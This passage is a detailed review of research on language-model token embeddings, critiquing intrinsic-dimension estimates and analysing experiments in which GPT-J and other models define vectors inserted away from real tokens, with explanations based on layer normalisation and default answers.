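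| GPT-2, 4,000 tokens | All vectors | Without the shortest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Median dimension, smaller radii | 507 | 41 |
| Share of tokens above 300 | 82% | 0% |
| Median dimension, larger radii | 46 | 57 |
| Manifold rejections | 3 | 2 |

The extreme dimensions disappeared, but the rejections remained. Quemy does not explain them, although testing 4,000 tokens at a threshold of 0.001 without correction would produce about four rejections by chance.

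The original median of 389 was already too high to show how many dimensions the tokens fill. By a rough calculation, an isotropic Gaussian cloud of the same size in all 768 dimensions would give slopes of only about 100 to 160 between the 10th and the 1,000th neighbour. The cloud's slope approaches 768 only at radii too small to contain any other token.

The short vectors in GPT-2 are not mainly glitch tokens. The tenth that Quemy removed contains about 5,000 tokens, many of them frequent. It includes only 50 of the 97 tokens that Land and Bartolo's method had confirmed as under-trained. A similar cluster might explain why the 2024 study found that the nearest 100 or so tokens to each Llemma token it plotted were all equally far away. Robinson and colleagues suspected rounding. Quemy did not examine Llemma, but a tight cluster of short vectors would produce the same pattern. That many equal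 distances would also explain Llemma's implausible median dimension of 4,096, the full width of the matrix.

The cluster also distorted comparisons between models. *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (Kataiwa and colleagues, 2025) had found that intrinsic dimension grows with model size in Pythia, and Quemy reproduced the figures, which rise from about 25 in the smaller models to 122 in the largest. Without the tenth of tokens that have the shortest vectors, the estimates for all six models were between 9.5 and 17. Scaling every vector to the same length had nearly the same effect without removing any tokens.

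After the trim, different regions of a matrix had nearly the same dimension, typically within about 10% of the dimension estimated for the whole vocabulary. This removes much of the support for the argument from varying dimension. It does not prove that the tokens lie on a manifold, because each region combines hundreds of tokens and the method underestimates dimensions above about 15. The results also fit weaker hypotheses, such as Bernas and colleagues' assumption that there are separate smooth patches around groups of related tokens.

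Using another common method, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion from Robinson, that tokens lie on a lower-dimensional manifold. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, they took each token's 1,200 nearest neighbours and counted the perpendicular directions needed to account for 95% of their variance. In GPT-2 medium, which has 1,024 dimensions, the count was 508 for "56", 599 for "Nissan" and 635 for the fragment "oit". But points from a random Gaussian cloud give a count of 611, so most of these values are hardly evidence of a low-dimensional surface. The lowest counts do mark groups of related tokens, such as numbers and years.

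### Do irregular tokens make a model's output unstable?

Robinson and colleagues also claim that a prompt with a rejected token will probably produce less stable responses than an equivalent prompt without one. They base this on a theorem about when irregularities in the token set survive into the output. Let w be the length of the model's context window, d the number of embedding dimensions, and n the dimension of a smooth surface that contains all the tokens. Suppose we record the model's next-token probabilities at m output positions. The theorem requires

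m > 2wn / d and m ≤ w

For almost every smooth function that could replace the transformer's layers, different inputs then produce different recorded outputs, and the outputs keep the shape of the input set, including its pinches and corners.

For GPT-2, Robinson and colleagues use the small-radius median of 389 for n. This gives 2 × 1,024 × 389 / 768 ≈ 1,037.3, so m must be at least 1,038. The condition fails because the context window has only 1,024 positions. With the larger-radius median of 14, 38 positions are enough, so the condition holds. The condition also fails for Llemma at small radii, but holds for Mistral and Pythia at both small and larger radii.

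The length of the window hardly matters, because it appears on both sides of the condition. A suitable m exists roughly when 2n is less than d, and GPT-2 narrowly fails this condition, with 2n = 778 and d = 768. It would pass easily with Quemy's median of 41 as n, but the surface must contain every token, not just the typical ones, and a quarter of GPT-2's small-radius estimates are above 531. A curve that winds enough also contains every token, and its n of 1 satisfies the condition for all four models. But if the curve is smooth, it has no irregularities to pass on.

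Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't imply instability. It holds for almost all smooth functions, but training doesn't pick a function at random, so a trained model could be an exception. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the effect, so a corner could survive in the output but change the probabilities by only a millionth. Robinson and colleagues didn't measure how much responses vary, and they leave this to future experiments. They suggest in their poster that irregular tokens may explain glitch tokens, but the tokens rejected for GPT-2 include neither " SolidGoldMagikarp" nor any of the other glitch tokens named above.

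In the closest experiment, *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts*, Robinson, Dey and Kushner (2025) prompted the language model Llemma with each of its 32,016 tokens in turn. They recorded the probabilities of the three most likely tokens at each of 30 output positions, which gave 90 numbers per prompt. They treated these numbers as coordinates and estimated each token's local dimension from them.

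The estimates were close to the larger-radius dimensions of the input matrix, with a median of about 10, and isolated tokens still had lower dimensions than the rest. The arrangement of the input vectors therefore affects the output. But the changes of slope in the input matrix were not clearly visible in the output, possibly because of noise in the estimated probabilities. One could test the instability claim directly by making the same small changes to prompts with rejected tokens and to prompts with other tokens of similar frequency, and comparing how much the responses change.

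## What models say about points where no token lies

In the December 2023 post that measured GPT-J's shells, mwatkins inserted vectors from the empty regions of the embedding space and had GPT-J define them as if they were words. Most of the answers were fluent. They described group members, non-members, small round objects, and holes, and did not define nearby tokens.

### The experiment

To repeat the experiment, we draw 4,096 independent Gaussian numbers and divide them by their norm, which gives a random direction v of length 1. The point at distance r from the centroid μ in this direction is

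p = μ + r v

We replace a token's row in the embedding matrix with p and use that token in a prompt. The main run used the prompt "A typical definition of 'X' is", followed by an opening quotation mark, with that token in place of X. According to a follow-up post by mwatkins, the temperature was 0, so the definitions differ only because the points differ.

The main run covered 112 distances from 0.018 to about 22,000, each 13% larger than the one before, with 100 random points at each. That makes 11,200 definitions, matching the description of the published data file. But the post mentions 6,000 outputs when introducing the list of themes, so mwatkins may have compiled that list from a smaller set.

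| Distance from the centroid | Typical definitions |
|---|---|
| 0 | "a person who is not a member of a group" |
| 0.5 | a member of a group or organisation |
| 1 | group members, people with power or authority, states of being, being able to do something |
| above 1 | also religious groups, royalty, outcasts, landscape features and holes; animals from about 1.2, plants from about 2.4 |
| 2 to 200 | also small, round, flat, pointed or yellowish-white things, often of metal, cloth, stone or wood |
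| above 500 | mostly members of a group with a common characteristic |

The definitions were most varied at distances of 5 to 10, well outside the shell of tokens. This is an impression from reading them, as the post includes no measure of variety.

Only one of the 112 distances falls within the shell, between 0.9 and 1.1. To sample this range better, mwatkins later generated definitions for 1,000 random points there and sorted them by hand in *1000 random noken definitions* ("noken" is short for non-token). Group membership accounted for 62.9%, being able to do something for 13.4%, making something for 10.5%, and states of being for 6.9%. Only eight definitions fitted none of the themes from the main run. Some sentences appear dozens of times, and many definitions reach the length limit at "people who are in a position", before specifying the position.

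### Counting themes

To chart the themes, mwatkins compiled keywords for each theme from the definitions, then counted how many of those same definitions at each distance contained one. The charts overlap, as mwatkins confirmed in a comment, because a definition that says "not a member" also contains "member" and counts towards both membership and non-membership.

The counting probably matched strings of letters rather than whole words. One keyword is "sin" with a space on each side, and the spaces make sense only if the program would otherwise find "sin" inside longer words. Most keywords don't have these spaces. "Making" would count as royalty because it contains "king", "narrow" as a pointed thing because it contains "arrow", and "ground" as round. Every definition that mentions the Church of England would count as a landscape feature, because "England" contains "land". The broad changes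 with distance don't depend on such errors, but the heights of the smaller charts might.

A more serious problem is the lack of a comparison with ordinary definitions. Dictionaries describe many nouns as small or flat objects and many others as kinds of people, so the charts can't show whether GPT-J produces these themes for empty points in particular or for definitions in general. Running the same prompt on random real words and on invented words would provide a baseline.

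The prompt also asks for a dictionary entry. One commenter suggested putting the vector into a story instead, for example as a character's name. This could show whether the themes come from the points or from the style of dictionaries.

### Other prompts and another centre

For two other prompts, mwatkins defined 50 random points at each of 18 distances. The first was "According to the dictionary, 'X' means", and the second named the Oxford English Dictionary instead.

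The results differed most near the centroid. At a distance of 0.1, about 90% of the definitions from the first prompt were "'to be' or 'to become'", and 95% of those from the second were "'to be' or 'to have'". Definitions about group membership did not appear until about 0.9 with the first prompt and 1 to 2 with the second. Further out, the familiar definitions returned, some almost word for word. The definitions were again most varied at around 5 to 10. With the first prompt, about half were about generic group membership at a distance of 500, and over three quarters were about membership at 10,000.

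The outer layers thus persist when the prompt changes, but the definition of the centre as a person does not. Even when mwatkins later changed only "is" to "would be" and the double quotation mark to a single one, GPT-J defined the centroid as a member of a group instead of a non-member.

Sampling around the origin instead of the centroid produced no coherent layers. GPT-J defined the origin as "a person who is a member of a group", but definitions at points only 0.05 away were as varied as those about 1.7 from the centroid. This is partly because the origin is itself 1.718 from the centroid. A random point at distance s from the origin is about √(1.718² + s²) from the centroid, so random points around the origin miss the inner layers. When s is large, the two distances are almost equal, so the generic definitions found beyond 500 from the centroid must also appear around the origin.

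Geometry doesn't explain why the definitions near the origin vary so much. Points 0.05 from the origin are at most 0.1 from each other, and elsewhere a shift of 0.1 usually leaves the definition unchanged.

### Moving away from real words

In February 2024, two follow-up posts examined what happens to the definition of a real word as its vector moves. For the first, mwatkins chose ten tokens that GPT-J could define well: " London", " transistor", " broccoli", " Laos", " purple", " radio", " laundry", " DNA", " thief" and " trumpet". Each vector moved along a straight line, inwards to the centroid and outwards to a distance of 1,000. These are some of the definitions along the line through " broccoli":

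| Distance from the centroid | Definition |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.197 | "a person who is not a member of a group" |
| 0.512 to 0.5256 | "a person who is a member of the British Royal Family" |
| 0.5258 to 0.532 | "garden vegetable" |
| 0.896 to 0.996, including the token | "a vegetable with a green head and a stalk" |
| 5.9 to 94.2 | "a vegetable with a large head and a stalk" |
| 128.5 to 145.40 | a small green vegetable with a pungent smell |
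| 145.44 to 172.7 | a member of a group with shared attitudes, beliefs and practices |
| 400 to 1,000 | a member of a group with a common characteristic |

For most of the other words, the model also began giving the definition at a distance of about 0.47 to 0.64 from the centroid and stopped at about 120 to 230. It can therefore still define a word when the distance from the centroid grows more than a hundredfold, but not when it shrinks by half.

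Near the boundaries, the generic membership formula sometimes included details related to the word's meaning. On the line through " Laos", GPT-J described a non-member of the Lao People's Revolutionary Party at 0.502 and a member of the Communist Party of Laos at 123.5. For " London", it described a member of the royal family at 0.479.

mwatkins also followed the straight line between each pair of the ten words. The definition usually switched about halfway, often through something vague, and closer inspection of several pairs found a hard border instead of a gradual blend. There were a few exceptions. Between " Laos" and " trumpet" was a kind of trumpet from the traditional music of Laos and Cambodia, and between " purple" and " trumpet" was a trumpet-shaped flower, usually red or purple.

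The borders are sharp partly because the temperature is 0. Even if the probabilities of two opening words change smoothly along the line, the output switches abruptly where one overtakes the other. Recording the probabilities would show how suddenly they change.

The second follow-up moved vectors in random directions. For each of the ten words and 54 non-token points, mwatkins added 100 random vectors at each of several lengths and compared the resulting definitions with the original. The first measure was how many of the 100 definitions were identical to the original, and the second was the average number of output tokens before a new definition diverged from it. Many definitions changed their wording but kept their subject, so a third measure counted those that still contained a chosen keyword.

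At a displacement of 0.1, most definitions stayed identical, and all three measures declined at larger displacements. mwatkins thought many of the curves looked like power laws, but seven to nine displacement lengths are too few to distinguish a power law from similar curves. The 54 points are also not typical, because mwatkins kept sampling until the collection contained a variety of definitions.

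For the ten words, traces of the original meaning remained even after a displacement of 4.6. But when mwatkins scaled each displaced vector back to the word's original distance from the centroid, almost nothing of the definition remained at distances greater than 1 from the word.

These results are consistent with each other. Suppose a word is at distance 1 from the centroid and we add a random vector of length n. This vector is nearly perpendicular to the word's displacement from the centroid, so the new point is about √(1 + n²) from the centroid. Scaling it back to distance 1 from the centroid multiplies the word's displacement by 1/√(1 + n²). For n = 1.6, this leaves 0.53 of the displacement and puts the point 0.97 from the word, close to the measured average of 0.964. A rescaled point at distance 1 from the word retains exactly half of that displacement.

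Definitions also changed roughly halfway from a word to the centroid and halfway between two words. As a rule of thumb, GPT-J stops defining a word as itself once the vector contains less than about half of the word's displacement from the centroid. When noise is added without rescaling, the vector keeps the whole displacement, so traces of the meaning can survive much more noise.

The rule also explains why random sampling doesn't find vegetables or transistors. On the sphere of radius 1 around the centroid, the regions that retain at least half of some token's displacement cover, in total, less than one part in 10²⁵⁰ of the surface.

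### Sixteen models

In April 2024, mwatkins extended the experiment to fifteen other base models (models not trained further to follow instructions). *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* counts four families but lists five besides GPT-J: GPT-2, Pythia, Mistral, OpenLLaMa and StableLM. Using the "would be" prompt, mwatkins had each model define 50 random points at each of about 15 distances.

The same themes recurred, sometimes in the same words. The numbers below are minimums, based on the post's lists and examples and on the raw outputs for Pythia-1b, which include a mention of the Church of England that the post's list omits.

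| Theme | Models, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Member or non-member of a group | 16 |
| Being in a state of being | 15 |
| Something that is not itself ("a thing that is not a thing") | 13 |
| Pieces of wood or metal | 13 |
| Holes | 11 |
| Non-member of the Church of England | 11 |
| Non-member of the clergy | 9 |
| Non-member of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints | 8 |

The last row is the most striking because the definition is so specific. However, a model counts even if it produced the definition only once in several hundred attempts, and the post gives no frequencies. The sixteen models are also not all independent cases, because GPT-J and the seven Pythia models were trained on versions of the same text collection, the Pile.

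The definitions also repeatedly mentioned political parties, nearly always communist ones, with a few exceptions such as the British Labour Party. mwatkins saw no mention of the US Democrats or Republicans and doubted that the training text could explain this.

Distances are hard to compare across models because tokens are on average 0.17 from the centroid in Mistral and 3.39 in small GPT-2. A point at distance 1 is therefore far outside the shell of tokens in Mistral but deep inside it in small GPT-2. GPT-J's average also supports the idea that the model adds a constant vector to every token. The average is 1.0002 with the model's 143 unused rows and 1.003 without them, so the unused rows are within about 0.2 of the centroid on average.

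Some models lack GPT-J's layers. With the post, mwatkins published the raw definitions for two other models in the files *OpenLLaMa-3b* and *Pythia-1b-deduped*. Their tokens are on average 1.25 and 1.05 from the centroid, respectively. The table gives a new count of how many of the 50 definitions at each distance contain "member".

| Distance from the centroid | OpenLLaMa-3b | Pythia-1b |
|---|---|---|
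| 0.1 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.25 (OpenLLaMa) or 0.3 (Pythia) | 48 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 19 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 15 |
| 1 | 7 | 15 |
| 2 | 9 | 16 |

OpenLLaMa-3b resembles GPT-J at distances of 0.25 or more from the centroid. Membership is the dominant theme near the centre, becomes rare among the tokens and beyond, and is common again at a distance of 50, where 27 of the 50 definitions mention it. Closer than 0.25, the model produces only loops such as "is a person who is a person who is" instead of definitions. In Pythia-1b, membership is about as common at a distance of 2 as at 0.5, and the definitions are already varied at 0.1.

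The definition of the centroid also varies. Pythia-1b's definition is a person in a state of mind to commit a crime, Pythia-2.8b's is "a thing that is not a thing", and Pythia-6.9b's is a thin piece of wood, bone or metal. Far from the centroid, GPT-2 and the three largest Pythia models produce nonsense and stray punctuation instead of generic definitions about membership. The evidence across models is therefore stronger for the recurring themes than for their arrangement in layers.

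mwatkins also noted that GPT-J's definitions rarely mention modern technology and seem to come from an older world or a child's picture book. This isn't true of every model to the same degree. OpenLLaMa-3b's definitions include a link to another page on the same website and a request to send a message to a server.

The April post also used the prompt "A typical definition of '' would be", followed by an opening quotation mark, with no vector inserted between the empty quotation marks. At temperature 0, all thirteen models with a listed answer defined the empty string as a person who is or is not a member of something. Pythia-2.8b and Pythia-12b named the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints.

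A colleague of mwatkins with access to the base version of GPT-4 got answers describing a person who isn't a member of the clergy for eleven different wordings of the question. At higher temperatures, GPT-4's answers included small round pieces of metal and objects with holes. A commenter on *What’s up with all the non-Mormons?* found an exception in cosmo-1b, a small model trained mostly on synthetic text, which completed the prompt with "the set of all functions from X to Y".

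### Glitch tokens as a substitute for GPT-3's empty points

Nobody outside OpenAI could insert vectors into GPT-3, so mwatkins used glitch tokens as a substitute. Many of these tokens are unusually close to or far from the centroid in GPT-J, and the same might be true in GPT-3. If so, asking GPT-3 to define them could resemble asking it to define a point away from the other tokens.

The December post lists eleven answers from two versions of GPT-3. Ten describe a person, usually by a group they do or don't belong to. The answer was a person outside the dominant culture for " SolidGoldMagikarp" and a person who is not a Jew for " davidjl". The eleventh answer, for "inventoryQuantity", was a small, usually round ornament.

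GPT-3's answers clearly resemble GPT-J's, but this doesn't establish where the tokens lie in GPT-3. A token's position in one model is a poor guide to its position in another: "inventoryQuantity" is 0.326 from the centroid in GPT-J, well inside the shell, but is among the furthest tokens in small GPT-2. The prompt's wording and punctuation also varied between tokens, and the post doesn't include GPT-3's definitions of rare but ordinary words for comparison. A better-controlled test on the same model is no longer possible because, according to *Exploring the petertodd Leilan duality in GPT-2 and GPT-J*, OpenAI withdrew GPT-3 at the end of 2023.

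### Later work on inserted vectors

No independent replication of the definition experiments seems to have appeared by December 2026, although GPT-J and most of the other models are still available. Two later papers use related methods for other purposes.

*Concept Tokens* (2026) searches for a useful non-token point. The method adds a new token to a model's vocabulary and substitutes it for a concept's name in several definitions of that concept. Training then adjusts only the new token's vector to make the definitions as predictable as possible. The paper hypothesizes that the vector that makes all the definitions most predictable also captures the concept. Such a search can reach the tiny regions with specific meanings that random sampling misses.

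*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) moves the vectors of real words along directions such as foolish–wise. The model rates each word on many scales before and after the change, as in a psychological questionnaire. Ratings on the other scales also shift, in proportion to the cosine between each scale's direction and the direction of the change. Unlike the definition experiments, this design has a baseline for every word and a numerical outcome, so it doesn't need hand-made lists of themes.

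## How far normalisation and default answers explain the definitions

Several commenters on mwatkins's first post suspected that layer normalisation explained the definitions. GPT-J's layers read a copy of the inserted vector that normalisation has scaled to a standard length, so the vector's direction matters far more than its size. mwatkins found this explanation plausible at first, but doubted it after GPT-J defined an empty pair of quotation marks, with no inserted vector, as a member of a group. That result is compatible with normalisation playing a part, because normalisation helps determine when a vector contains little that GPT-J can use, and the prompt determines the answer in that case.

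### What the first layer reads

An inserted point is p = μ + r v, where μ is the centroid, r the distance from it and v a random direction. The centroid is 1.718 from the origin and v is nearly perpendicular to μ, so p has a length of √(1.718² + r²). Its cosine with the centroid is

1.718 / √(1.718² + r²)

and its cosine with v is r divided by the same square root. The last column of the table concerns the deeper layers and rests on an assumption explained below.

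| Distance r | Cosine with centroid | Cosine with v | Angle by which the layers turn p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 89° |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 89° |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 87° |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.99 | 84° |
| 100 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 45° |
| 500 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 11° |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.6° |

At a distance of 0.1, the first layer receives almost the same vector whatever v is, and as expected, the definitions there are nearly identical. The centroid's share drops mostly between distances of 1 and 10. At 100, the cosine is 0.017, about the same as the chance overlap between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Because the cosine depends only on the distance r, points at the same distance from the centroid should get similar kinds of definitions, and they do. These figures leave out the learned numbers g and b and assume that the centroid's entries average about zero. If they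 don't, subtracting the mean removes part of the offset, and the layers of definitions should be narrower.

Normalisation also accounts for the varied definitions around the origin, because it divides each vector by its own size and so magnifies differences between short vectors. Two random points 0.05 from the origin are about 0.07 apart, and so are two random points 0.05 from the centroid. If GPT-J uses the same ε as GPT-2, normalisation puts the pair near the origin about 22 apart, half the normalised distance between two unrelated tokens. The pair near the centroid ends up only 2.6 apart.

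The relevant unit of distance in this calculation is the length of the centroid, which differs between models. If the centroid is close to the origin, its influence should fade quickly with distance. Untied input matrices like Pythia's usually have small offsets, which might be why Pythia-1b's definitions are already varied at a distance of 0.1. Plotting the themes of all sixteen models against the angle between p and the centroid, instead of the distance, would test this.

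### Why the definitions still change far away

Beyond a distance of 100 from the centroid, p turns by only one more degree, however far it moves. If only the first layer's input mattered, the definitions should stay the same from there on. But with the prompt "According to the dictionary", definitions about group membership became steadily more common between 500 and 10,000. The line through " broccoli" shows the mismatch more clearly. GPT-J keeps describing a vegetable between 5.9 and 94, although the vector turns by 15 degrees. The definition then changes to a member of a group between 94 and 400, where the vector turns by less than one degree.

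Length can still matter because the residual stream keeps its full length. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), a layer's computation depends far more on the stream's direction than on its size. A layer therefore adds about as much to a long stream as to a short one. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) argues that, to overwrite the stream, a layer would need an output of similar length. In that paper's example, L layers have each added an independent random vector of length 1. The squared lengths add up, so the stream is about √L long, and the next layer's output must be about that long to have a comparable effect.

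As this implies, the residual stream's norm grows from layer to layer in trained models. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found that it grows by about 4.5% per layer in GPT-2 XL, or roughly eightfold over 48 layers. They suggest that a layer cannot easily cancel what is already in the stream but can easily outweigh it with a larger vector. In GPT-J, the average norm grows by a factor of 3.1 over the five layers that *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) examined.

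GPT-J's layers may add too little to an inserted vector of length 500 to change its direction much. The last column of the table assumes that the layers' additions sum to a vector of length 100 at right angles to p, where 100 is an invented figure for illustration. Under this assumption, the layers replace the direction of p almost entirely at distances up to 10 from the centroid, turn it by 45 degrees at 100 and barely affect it at 10,000. Far from the centroid, the deeper layers therefore receive nearly the same raw vector as the first layer. This affects the definition because GPT-J produces it at later positions, which receive information about the inserted vector only through attention, and training has fitted the deeper attention steps to vectors that earlier layers have already processed.

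A direct measurement could confirm this. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured the ratio of each layer's output length to the length of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B, and found that it drops sharply near the middle of the network. In GPT-J, the same ratio measured at the position of the inserted vector should fall in proportion to 1/r at large distances, and the definitions should become generic where it gets small.

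A simpler experiment would change only the vector's length. Dividing the whole " broccoli" vector at distance 400 by 10 keeps its direction, so the first layer's input stays the same, but the layers' additions become ten times as large relative to the vector. If GPT-J then describes a vegetable again, swamping is the cause. The model should run in 32-bit arithmetic, because rounding at lower precision can also erase small additions to large numbers.

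*You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) describes a GPT-2 without LayerNorm, and repeating the definition experiment on it would be another test of the role of normalisation. The test would be informative only at moderate distances, because without normalisation a very long vector would overwhelm every layer directly.

### Why variety peaks outside the shell

The definitions were most varied at distances of 5 to 10. This surprised mwatkins because the tokens are at a distance of about 1, but a random point at that distance has little else in common with a token. It is about √2 from a typical token, and even the closest-matching token typically has a cosine of only 0.067 with v, far below the half of a word's displacement that GPT-J needs.

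For a real token at distance 1, the part that distinguishes it from other tokens has a cosine of 0.50 with the whole vector. Training has fitted the layers to such parts, so this is enough to produce a specific definition. A random direction contains only faint traces of many features and presumably needs a larger share of the vector to change the answer. Its cosine with the whole vector rises to 0.95 at distance 5 and 0.99 at distance 10, and can increase almost no further. At larger distances, swamping weakens any effect it has. Together, the rising cosine and swamping predict that definitions vary most somewhere outside the shell, but the exact distance depends on how much GPT-J's layers add.

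### The answer that the prompt supplies

Geometry does not explain why the generic answer is a person who belongs to a group. Even without an inserted vector, a prompt that breaks off at the start of a definition makes some continuations more likely than others. Suppose "a person" scores 2 points higher than any other opening. A vector that shifts the scores by about 0.5 will hardly ever overturn this lead, while one that shifts them by 5 often will. At temperature 0, the model gives the default answer whenever the vector's effect is too weak to overturn the lead.

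The empty-string prompt shows how GPT-J answers when there is no word to define. mwatkins took the result as evidence against normalisation, because the prompt contained only ordinary tokens and still produced a familiar definition. The result proves that the definition needs no unusual vector, but it doesn't explain why some inserted vectors get this definition and others do not. Normalisation and swamping help explain that difference. Near the centroid, all points look alike after normalisation, so v has almost no effect. Very far from it, the deeper layers receive a vector that the earlier ones have hardly processed.

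GPT-J's definition of the origin fits this combined account. Normalising a vector of zeros gives zeros, so the first layer receives only the learned constant b. GPT-J defined this point as "a person who is a member of a group", the same definition it gave for the empty string, though the two prompts were worded slightly differently.

The default account also predicts that changing the prompt will change the definitions most where the vector has the least effect. This matches the results near the centroid, where both prompts that mention a dictionary replaced group membership with "to be" and similar verbs. If these are defaults, the same two prompts should also produce them for an empty string, which would be easy to check.

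In some models, the centroid does not behave like an empty string. Pythia-2.8b defines the centroid as "a thing that is not a thing", but the empty string as a person outside the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. The centroid is still a particular input, and the layers can respond to it. One commenter suggested that the contradictory definition arises because a property of the word should come next after "a thing that is not", but attention retrieves none from the inserted vector. The model then falls back on its simple tendency to repeat earlier words and outputs "a thing" again. If so, blocking attention to the first "thing" should produce a sensible property instead.

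### What inserted vectors reveal

Researchers also insert a model's internal vectors into prompts to find out what they encode. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) takes a vector from one run of a model and places it in a separate prompt that leads the model to put the vector's content into words. SelfIE, a closely related method, prompts the model to explain the vector. Both methods resemble mwatkins's, except that their vectors come from processing real text and so have content to recover.

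Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, applied this method to features from sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal vectors down into many directions, with only a few active at a time. They asked models such as Gemma 2B for the meaning of the word "X" and replaced the vector at "X" with a feature's direction multiplied by a scale. At a good scale, many explanations were correct. In a sample of 100 features where the method had disagreed with existing labels, its explanation was right for at least 63 by a lenient standard.

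When the scale was too small, the model gave contradictory explanations, much like the varied definitions around GPT-J's origin. When it was too large, the explanations were generic, for example that "X" is a word or phrase for some particular thing. The researchers also measured the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer, which was usually lowest at small scales and sometimes at exactly zero. The model can therefore be most certain how to begin a definition when the inserted vector is zero, as the default account implies.

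The closest parallel to GPT-J is in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026). They insert αh + b into a frozen model, where h is the direction to explain, α a learned number and b a learned constant vector. This has the same form as μ + r v. For features of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding b to an adapter that had only the learned scale α lowered the loss on unseen features from 4.54 to 1.79, and their best adapter reached 1.62. Adding b accounts for about 85% of the best adapter's improvement over inserting h unchanged.

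To find out what b contributes, Pepper and colleagues trained a version on descriptions in capital letters and then varied the scale of h. They scored each description by having the model write short texts to fit it and counting how many of the texts activated the feature.

| Scale of h | Descriptions in capitals | Texts that activated the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 13% |
| 1.3 | 99% | 41% |
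| 2.1 | 80% | 43% |
| 3.4 | 17% | 39% |
| 5.5 | 1% | 25% |

At small scales, b dominates and the descriptions have the right format but generic content. Descriptions are most accurate at middle scales, where both parts affect the output. At the largest scale they often deteriorate. For example, a feature for event handling in program code was described as "a preposition". GPT-J's definitions also go from generic to varied to generic as r grows. Unlike b, GPT-J's centroid was not trained to draw out descriptions, so the parallel supports the mechanism but not any particular default.

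When h is zero, only b remains, and the default answer can be strangely specific. An adapter trained on Wikipedia topics made Llama describe the composer of *Eugene Onegin*, and another made a Qwen model describe "the 1976 outbreak of the Ebola virus in Zaire". A specific definition therefore does not show that the input direction contained specific information.

Pepper and colleagues also inserted vectors for nearly 50,000 Wikipedia topics. Without a trained adapter, the best of Llama's six descriptions identified the right topic in only 1.3% of cases, compared with 94% with their best adapter. For the event-handling feature, the untrained method produced "a small hill or mound of earth", which resembles the definitions in mwatkins's lists. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* that models cannot always explain such vectors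 without further training. GPT-J had no such training, so its definition of a random point, however fluent, is weak evidence that the point has that meaning.

### Between apples and bananas

Points between related tokens are a more favourable case, because they keep much of what distinguishes both. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) moved in a straight line from the vector of "apples" to that of "bananas" and asked questions about each point. Llama 3's answer changed smoothly from yes to no when they asked whether the thing was red, but stayed yes when they asked whether it was a fruit. When they asked the models to repeat the word, no third token appeared at any point between the two.

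Recording probabilities also helps explain the hard borders that mwatkins found between words. Marro and colleagues tested 50 pairs of objects with four yes-or-no questions each, at 40 steps along every line. They divided the steepest change in an answer's probability by its total range. On a line of length 1, a steady change would score 1 and a sudden jump about 40. The average was 6.2, so most answers changed within a fairly short part of the line, but without a jump. This suggests temperature 0 makes the borders look harder than they are. Their models and questions differ from mwatkins's, so GPT-J's borders might still be steeper.

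A point on the line is not always a simple mixture of its two ends. In about 21% of cases, the probability of "yes" or "no" at some point was at least five percentage points outside the range set by the two tokens. The share ranged from 10% in Gemma 2 to 32% in Llama 3. Under the default account, one possible reason is that the midpoint contains less of either word, so the prompt's bias toward one answer may have more influence.

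In several models, green was the most common colour halfway between apples and bananas. Marro and colleagues infer that these models represent an in-between fruit that is neither red nor yellow. But apples and unripe bananas are both often green, so green can become the most likely answer as red and yellow become less likely, even if the models represent no third fruit. Under either explanation, the results do not extend to random points in GPT-J's embedding space, which contain almost no component of any token's embedding.

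### Other proposals

One commenter argued that the centroid points to where the vocabulary is densest. If a language had a hundred words for snow, their vectors would be similar and would pull the average towards snow. Similar vectors pull any average this way, but the effect can explain little of GPT-J's offset of 1.718. Most of that offset probably comes from the constant vector that the original code added to every token, and the average of the learned rows seems to contribute only about 0.055.

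Another suggestion was that distances of 5 to 10 belong to concepts that take several tokens, such as "spotted salamander". Models do build single vectors for multi-token words. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that early layers gather the pieces at the last token and retrieve a vector for the whole word. These vectors can serve as new entries in the input vocabulary, although 23% of the multi-token words could never be decoded from the last token. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) found that attention writes a signal from the earlier pieces, and the feed-forward network merges it with the current piece. That study artificially split ordinary words, so the process may differ for words that always need several tokens.

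Vectors from deeper in the network also tend to be longer than token vectors, so distances of 5 to 10 are plausible for them. But a random direction still wouldn't point close to any of them. Even with a billion such concepts in random directions, the closest would typically have a cosine of only about 0.1 with v. Inserting the vectors of known multi-token words at different distances would be a fairer test of the idea.

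A third commenter, starting from superposition, speculated that a model divides the space into regions by length as well as direction. Near the centroid there might be room only for broad concepts, and far outside the shell nothing in training would have required fine distinctions. Normalisation makes the claim about the centroid concrete, since all points within 0.1 of the centroid have directions within about three degrees of the centroid's own. GPT-J's definitions become more varied up to a distance of 5 to 10, whereas the proposal predicts that they become coarser as soon as one leaves the shell.

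mwatkins's own tentative reading was that the definitions reveal a primitive ontology, a basic scheme for sorting the world. The emphasis on members, non-members and common characteristics reminded mwatkins of set theory. But dictionaries usually define a noun by naming a class and then what sets the thing apart within it. Any model that imitates dictionaries will therefore talk about classes, whether or not it organises its own concepts that way. The effect of the prompt on the definitions near the centroid also counts against a fixed scheme built around that point.

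### Where the themes might come from

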